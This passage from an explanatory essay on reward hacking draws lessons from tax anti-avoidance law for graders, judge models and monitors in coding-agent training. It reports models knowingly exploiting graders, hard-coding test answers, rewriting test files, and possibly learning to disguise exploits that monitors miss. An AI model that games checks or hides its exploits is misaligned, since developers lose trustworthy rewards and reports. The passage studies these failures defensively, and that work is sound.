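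*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how consistently judge models apply broad principles. Five models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from the written constitution for Anthropic's Claude. The models failed to agree unanimously in more than half the cases for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% of cases for a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit.

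Unanimity is a demanding test, because five judges who each independently gave the wrong answer 13% of the time would all agree in only about half the cases. Many of the rules were also vaguer than "no manipulation of the grader". Instructions on how to interpret a rule, such as to read it narrowly, often reduced the disagreement. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recommend borrowing such methods from law because current AI training has few good ways to resolve ambiguity.

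Disagreement between judges in court is unfair to the people involved, but in training, mistakes that all the judges share are probably worse than disagreement. Disagreement shows the team that the standard is unclear, while an exploit that every judge accepts earns reward each time. This is a reason to favour mechanical checks, whose mistakes are less likely to match those of a language model.

### Stumbling on an exploit or breaking a rule knowingly

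*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that reward hacking often means optimising an objective exactly as its designers wrote it. A system can do this without knowing what the designers wanted. Eurisko, for example, could exploit the rules of Traveller with no idea what the organisers thought a good battle should look like.

Recent language models often know more. METR found that o3, when asked, said its hacks went against the user's intentions. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiments, the models mentioned the relevant rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. This suggests they were aware of the rule, though it doesn't prove they fully understood it. The share of violations that didn't mention the rule ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models, and the two models with the highest shares were among the four that obeyed most often.

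The wording of a request can also affect what a model appears to know. In SocioHack, models often refused direct requests to find loopholes but almost never refused to maximise points, even when this led them to exploit loopholes. Kolt and colleagues warn that legal concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. A grader can avoid this problem by judging the model's actions rather than its intent.

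The legal analysis of deterrence applies to a system that understands the standard and can predict how a judge will apply it. Such a system might avoid an exploit it has never tried, as Weisbach expects a tax planner to do. For a system that finds exploits by chance, only the analysis of the effort needed to write and apply prohibitions is relevant.

Understanding also makes a system more dangerous. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that AI systems may learn which misbehaviour people can detect and switch to the kind they can't. A good tax adviser similarly knows which arrangements the authorities are likely to challenge and chooses others.

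*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes obeying the law to avoid sanctions from taking an "internal point of view", which means accepting the law as a reason to act. An AI system that took this view would follow the standard even when nobody checked. But a grader that observes only good behaviour can't distinguish this system from one that complies to avoid penalties.

### Which lessons carry over

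The cost formula carries over best to reward design. It depends on how many cases there are and what each one costs, and it applies whether or not anyone reads the prohibition. A training team can also measure some of these costs more easily than a legislature can, but it can't assume that a rare exploit will stay rare.

The case for simple rules backed by a standard also holds for reward design, but for a different reason. Weisbach wanted the standard mainly to discourage people from looking for gaps. In training, models will keep finding gaps by chance, so the standard is more useful for catching unlisted exploits before they spread. That requires a judge that can recognise them, and the coding experiments showed that even a judge that does well on labelled examples may fail during training.

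Tax law's warnings about vagueness apply only partly to reward design. Unfairness to the taxpayer has no equivalent, but an unclear standard can still discourage honest work, and different judge models can apply it differently. Tax law's reliance on heavy penalties applies least, because most tax schemes go unexamined, whereas a grader that reliably catches exploits can often just remove the reward.

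## How can a list of checks and a general standard be combined?

Tax authorities usually combine a list with a general standard. They list known schemes in terms broad enough to cover close variants, then apply the general standard to schemes the list misses. In 2026, several AI developers published similar arrangements for training coding agents.

### A list that covers close relatives

American taxpayers must tell the IRS when they take part in certain kinds of deal, known as reportable transactions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *26 CFR § 1.6011–4* (2004) defines one kind, the *listed transaction*, as a deal that is "the same as or substantially similar to" a type that the IRS has identified as tax avoidance. Two deals are substantially similar if they are meant to produce similar tax results and share either their facts or their strategy. The regulation requires a broad interpretation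 of the phrase "substantially similar".

The IRS put Son of BOSS on the list in 2000. If a planner had then replaced the options with a short sale, the strategy would have been the same, so his clients would still have had to report the deal.

The same wording could help with a list of exploits. If the list for the date agent bans code that returns 366 for the test dates, a text search won't find code that returns 365 + 1. A judge model that compares each solution with the listed tricks should catch both. Comparing a solution with a known case is probably also easier than deciding whether it manipulates the grader in any way. But the wording doesn't help with a strategy unlike anything on the list.

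### Describing schemes by their features

The UK's regime for disclosing tax avoidance schemes, introduced in 2004, identifies schemes by features they tend to share. These "hallmarks" include a promoter who wants to hide the scheme from competitors or the tax authority, HMRC, and a fee so high that only a valuable tax saving could justify it. If a scheme has a hallmark and a tax advantage is one of its main benefits, the promoter normally has to report it. HMRC then issues a reference number, which clients put on their tax returns.

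The American regulation also used some features of this kind. In 2004, its six categories included confidential deals, large losses, and deals in which the client got the fee back if the tax benefit failed.

A tax scheme with a hallmark may be legal. Hallmarks such as secrecy and high fees are useful because they are easy to check and hard for a promoter to give up, since he relies on them to make money. In training, the equivalent might be a pass on a task that the model nearly always fails. Such a pass doesn't prove that the model cheated, but an exploit has to raise the reward to spread, so successful exploits tend to produce these unexpected passes.

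Both countries can use broad definitions because reporting a deal doesn't cancel its tax benefit. An honest taxpayer caught by a loose definition only has to fill in a form. The penalties for not reporting are much heavier. The law firm Flaster Greenberg puts them at $100,000 for an individual who fails to report a listed transaction and $200,000 for anyone else, compared with $10,000 and $50,000 for other reportable transactions.

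### What it costs to list a scheme

For years the IRS could list a scheme by publishing a notice. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in *Mann Construction* that a notice on employee-benefit plans that used life insurance was invalid because the IRS hadn't first asked for public comment, the National Law Review reports. The case went back to the trial court, which set the notice aside for every taxpayer in the country, according to Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Court Magnifies IRS Loss on Listed Transaction Notice*.

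The IRS has spent a decade trying to make owners of small captive insurers, the arrangement in *Patel*, report what they do. *Same judge, different outcome*, in Insurance Business, describes one legal challenge to this effort. The IRS issued a notice in 2016, and CIC Services, which manages such insurers, sued in 2017. The Supreme Court let the case proceed in 2021, and a judge threw out the notice in 2022.

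The IRS then proposed a formal regulation, received more than 100 comments and issued the final version in January 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*. The same judge upheld it, but in April 2026 a Texas court struck down the part that made some of these arrangements listed transactions. Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Vacates IRS Listed Transaction Rule for Micro-Captive Insurance Arrangements* (2026) reports that the court did so because the IRS had no evidence that most of the transactions meeting its criteria avoided tax. Both sides have appealed, according to Mealey's *IRS Cross-Appeals Ruling That Vacated Microcaptive Listed Transaction Rule* (2026).

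The label itself can hurt honest taxpayers. A specialist quoted in Accounting Today's *Court rules micro-captives not listed transactions* said that some accounting firms won't complete a return that involves a listed transaction.

The Texas court's objection applies to graders too. Before a team lets a check take away reward, it should know what share of the rollouts the check flags are really exploits.

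The court left in place a milder category, the *transaction of interest*. Since 2007 the IRS has been able to use it for deals that it suspects but doesn't know enough about to list. Taxpayers have to report these deals as well, and their reports can supply the missing evidence. A training team can get the same benefit by logging what a new check flags for a while before letting it change any rewards, much as Avalon-M1's developers do.

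### How a standard turns into rules

Authorities often attack a new scheme under a general rule and write a specific one once they understand it. In 2000 the IRS issued a notice rejecting Son of BOSS on the general ground that the losses weren't real, and a detailed regulation on liabilities followed three years later. Canada's Parliament did something similar in 2013 for the kind of deal in *Deans Knight*, adding a rule for investors who acquire more than 75% of the value of a company's shares, but not control, in order to use its losses. The courts still had to judge the *Deans Knight* transaction under the general rule because it predated the specific one.

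Precedent can have the same effect, as it did for small captive insurers after *Patel*. The first judge has to examine an arrangement's premiums, its claims and why its owners set it up, but the next judge can largely compare the facts of the two cases. In Kaplow's terms, the first court works out the law's content, and later courts only have to apply it.

Precedent can also preserve a loophole, as *Helmer* did for the planners behind Son of BOSS.

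A judge model normally reads each rollout with the same prompt and no memory of earlier decisions, so developers have to add the decided cases that serve as precedent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a version of this for screening training tasks. A judge applied more than 15 quality checks to each task. Human annotators measured how well the checks worked, and the developers expanded the definitions when they found new flaws. One such flaw was in a group of tasks where agents had to study a program by using it, but nothing stopped them from taking the program file apart.

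Including decided cases in the prompt also makes the judge more expensive to run. At the prices in the earlier example, adding 40 cases of 500 tokens each to a 20,000-token judge call would double its cost. Turning the clearest cases into mechanical checks and leaving only the difficult ones in the prompt may then be cheaper.

### Using a monitor to find exploits

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* suggests a combination in which a monitor looks for exploits during training. When it finds one, the developers fix the scoring code instead of punishing the model, so the monitor's verdict stays out of the reward.

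Using a monitor's flags only to find and fix flaws in the reward function puts less pressure on the monitor than penalising flagged rollouts. Suppose an exploit earns 1 point and comes in two versions. The monitor catches the plain version 90% of the time and the disguised version 10% of the time. If the developers give zero to every flagged rollout, the plain version earns 0.1 points on average and the disguised version earns 0.9, so training favours the disguise. If they use the flags only to find and fix the flaw, both versions earn 1 point before the fix and nothing after it, so training doesn't favour the disguise.

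Dropping flagged rollouts from training falls between these two options. Training still reinforces the disguised version more often, because more of its rollouts remain, but it doesn't actively discourage the plain one.

METR's approach also works with a weaker monitor. To take reward away reliably, a monitor has to catch nearly every rollout that uses an exploit, but to reveal a flaw it only has to catch one. If the model uses the disguised version 50 times, and each use has an independent 10% chance of detection, the monitor will flag at least one of them with a probability of

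1 − 0.9^50 = 99.5%.

Developers can't fix an exploit that the monitor misses, so the exploits that survive a long training run will still tend to be ones it can't detect. Under METR's proposal, the model also keeps getting reward for an exploit until the fix is ready, and some exploits have no obvious fix. METR calls the approach more difficult than punishing the model.

People also need to review the flagged runs. METR looked for suspicious runs in its own tests by inspecting unusually high scores where scores had no upper limit, and by using a monitor model where scores stopped at 1. Both methods produced so many false positives that METR used them only to choose runs for manual review.

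### Three published pipelines

Three technical reports from 2026 describe how developers of coding models combine mechanical checks with judges. *IQuest-Q1* covers a 320-billion-parameter model from IQuest Research, Reflection's report covers the 501-billion-parameter Beam, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* covers two models from Poolside, the larger with 226 billion parameters.

| | *IQuest-Q1* | *Beam Model Technical Report* | *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* |
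|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical checks on tasks | Clean version history, no leaked solutions, isolated environments | Clean version history; the reference solution must pass the tests and the unmodified code must fail | The reference solution must pass the tests and an empty one must fail |
| Mechanical checks on rollouts | Network limits and rules that block suspicious commands | Tests run in a separate environment | A fixed sequence of checks for format errors, early exits, timeouts and test results |
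| Role of the judge model | Audits rollouts alongside search rules | Screens tasks, then reads submissions that pass the tests | Reads benchmark runs, outside training |
| Result of a flag | Exclusion from training if confirmed, further review if only suspicious | Zero reward | Manual review |

IQuest's developers come closest to METR's proposal, since they turn the hacks they observe into new blocking rules. When a rule stops a command, the agent receives an explanation and can carry on with the task. A harmless mistake therefore doesn't end an honest attempt, but the agent also learns where the boundary is. The developers still exclude confirmed hacks, and their reinforcement learning design penalizes reward hacking. A model's diagnosis can affect the reward only if the record of the agent's actions supports it, which should reduce false positives.

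Beam's judge reads only submissions that passed the tests, because the rest get no reward anyway. This saves a lot of money in a run with more than 100 million rollouts, where even a one-cent call for each would cost over $1 million. But the judge's verdict changes the reward, so training can favour hacks that the judge misses.

Reflection's developers did much of their work before training. They gave an adversarial agent a full taxonomy of reward hacks, had it try to fool the graders of command-line tasks, and discarded every task it hacked. In one review of coding tasks, they called a model three times on each criterion and rejected the task if any valid answer was negative. If each call wrongly rejected 5% of good tasks and the mistakes were independent, a single criterion would remove 14% of the good tasks. That may be acceptable for tasks, which developers can replace, but it would be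 a high error rate for penalising rollouts.

Poolside's reward was entirely mechanical. An early exit or a badly formatted command carried a 0.1-point penalty, a timeout received zero, and only passing the task's own tests or answer check earned the full point. The judge had no influence on training, so the model could not learn to evade it. Poolside found no significant reward hacking in its benchmark runs, but it had built the judge to look for particular strategies, such as copying the fix from version history or the web, so the judge resembles a list of specific checks more than a general standard.

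The descriptions of these safeguards give no catch rates or false-positive rates for the judges, so they are better evidence of what developers do than of how well the safeguards work.

### A combined design for the date agent

Suppose the date agent's team combines these methods and runs its first audit after 100,000 rollouts, of which 2,000 are exploits and 98,000 are honest attempts. The numbers are illustrative and mostly follow the earlier cost example.

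The first stage checks a property of every rollout, using the fresh-environment replay that Zhao and colleagues built. Suppose this check stops 1,400 exploits, such as rewritten test files, and wrongly fails 98 honest solutions. The other 600 exploits, including the 366 hard-coded ones, would still earn reward, as would the 30,000 honest solutions that pass.

In the second stage, a strong judge reads 1,000 suspicious passes that the team picks, mostly from tasks where every other attempt failed. Having it read all 30,600 passing solutions would cost only $3,060, at ten cents a call, but it would flag about 1,500 honest solutions for people to review. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 are exploits. The judge also reads a random 2% of the remaining 29,600 passes, 592 solutions that include six exploits.

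If the judge catches 87% of exploits and flags 5% of honest solutions, close to the rates Wong and colleagues measured for Kimi K2.5, it flags 266 exploits and 64 honest solutions. Flagged rollouts keep their reward at this stage.

An engineer then spends five minutes on each flagged solution. She confirms that 260 are exploits, clears 60 and leaves ten undecided. The exploits use five different tricks, and the team writes a new check for each. For the hard-coded 366, the grader draws new dates for every rollout and compares the function's answers with a trusted calendar program, which also stops solutions that write the number as 365 + 1.

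| Stage | Rollouts examined | Exploits caught | Honest work flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property check | 100,000 | 1,400 of 2,000 | 98 | $9,100 |
| Judge | 1,592 | 266 of the remaining 600 | 64 | $6,159 |
| Human review | 330 | 260 confirmed | none, with ten cases undecided | $4,125 |
| Five new checks | All later rollouts | 540 of every 600 that pass the property check | to be measured before use | $6,000 |

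The judge read only about half of the remaining exploits, but the new checks stop 90% of them because each check applies to every rollout that uses the trick it targets, including unreviewed ones.

The team uses the random sample to estimate how many exploits the search for suspicious passes misses. The judge finds about five exploits among the 592 sampled solutions, which suggests about 250 among the 29,600 passes that the team didn't consider suspicious. The true number in this example is 300. With only five cases, the plausible range is roughly 80 to 580, so a team that needs a more precise estimate needs a larger sample. METR reviewed a similar mix when OpenAI ran a classifier over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random others.

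The first audit costs about $25,400. Suppose the team repeats it after every 100,000 rollouts and finds one new exploit each time. Each later audit costs about $2,700 because there are fewer exploits to review, so auditing the whole run of a million rollouts costs about $50,000. That is over three times the $15,600 for the twelve patches in the earlier example. Exploits earn reward about 1,140 times instead of 6,000, which saves less than $5,000 if each instance costs $1.

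On those figures, the combined design isn't worth the money unless it stops an exploit from taking over. At the earlier estimate of almost $1,000 lost per training step, it would pay for itself by preventing the loss of about 30 steps.

The team should then audit more often than every 100 steps (100,000 rollouts), because an exploit can spread as quickly as the one in Arctic-SWE. The judge calls cost about $160 per 100 steps, so the team could run them every ten steps for about $16 each time and call in the engineer when something new appears.

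### Who settles doubtful cases?

Suppose one of the ten undecided solutions contains a table of every leap year from 1900 to 2100. The table is correct for any date the software is likely to handle, but wrong for 2104. It could be a lazy but acceptable solution or a way of avoiding the task, depending on what the software is for. The person who wrote the task is best placed to decide which it is.

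METR found that in one programming task, o3 often acted as if the environment contained the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were none. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behaviour looked like something the model had learned by hacking in training, but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was cheating.

Running the code can settle some disputes. If a reviewer can produce an ordinary input that the solution gets wrong, the team can add it to the tests and stop arguing about the agent's intent. Running code can also expose unfair tests. When a task's tests seemed unfairly narrow, Reflection's judge tried, where practical, to write a reasonable solution that they rejected.

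The team can leave doubtful rollouts out of the update until someone decides whether they are hacks, to avoid rewarding a hack or penalising honest work. It should then add the decision and the reason for it to the judge's prompt as a precedent. An engineer whose own run looks better with a higher score shouldn't make the final decision, for the same reason that HMRC has to consult an independent panel.

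Human review may also become less reliable. METR easily recognised some hacks because the model described its plan, but others took careful reading and knowledge of the task to spot. It expects that people may eventually lose confidence in their own reviews.

### When the judge and the checks miss the same exploit

Property checks and a judge that reads everything protect a grader well together only if they fail on different rollouts. If the checks miss 30% of exploits and the judge misses 13% of those, about 4% of all exploits get through. If the same features confuse both, so that the judge misses half of what the checks miss, 15% get through.

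*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on what a monitor can do with information from the grader alone. Suppose the date agent's tests include no century years, so they accept a function that wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. If the calendar really worked that way, the function would be correct, but the agent's answers, the rewards and the course of training would be the same. A monitor that sees only this record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Longer records and repeated queries to the same grader don't help.

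The proof doesn't cover a judge that can use the calendar rules to detect that the code ignores the leap-year exception for century years. If the judge lacks information about that exception, reading more rollouts won't reveal the error. The team needs to get that information from elsewhere, such as another program or an expert.

Comparing two detection methods gives a rough idea of what both miss. When METR tried its two methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model, both found two hacks, the monitor found another two, and the search for high scores found one more. If the methods made independent mistakes, the usual estimate of the total is

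4 × 3 / 2 = 6,

which is one more than the five they found together. The sample is tiny, and a shared blind spot would make the estimate too low, because neither method would ever find the exploits in it.

A team can test more directly for blind spots shared by its judge and its checks by planting loopholes in environments. Roth and colleagues plant them through a layer of software between the agent and its environment, so the same loopholes can be used in many environments. The team could then run its judge and its checks on rollouts from these environments and count how many known hacks get past both. It should use copies set aside for testing, since planting loopholes in the training environments could teach the model to look for them.

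### Can the list grow too long?

A long list of checks costs money to run, and its false positives may also become a problem. Suppose each check wrongly flags one honest rollout in 10,000, and the mistakes don't overlap much. A hundred checks would then flag about 1% of honest rollouts, and 500 would flag almost 5%, as much as the judge does.

Tax lists tend to grow. In July 2026, for example, the IRS issued a final regulation that added arrangements using charitable remainder annuity trusts to its listed transactions (Cohn, 2026, *IRS rules label CRATs listed transactions*).

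To shorten its list, a training team should keep a copy of every confirmed exploit and run them all against the grader with one check removed. If the other checks still stop every exploit, the removed check may be unnecessary. In the date agent's case, drawing new dates for each rollout would remove the need for separate checks for 366, 365 + 1 and tables of the test answers. This test can't show whether the removed check also stopped variants that nobody has seen, so for a while the team should keep logging what that check would have flagged.

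The number of checks also matters less if they belong to different graders. The fixes in *Avalon-M1*, for example, averaged fewer than three per repository. Maintaining the full list across many environments takes work, but each rollout has to pass only the few checks for its own task.
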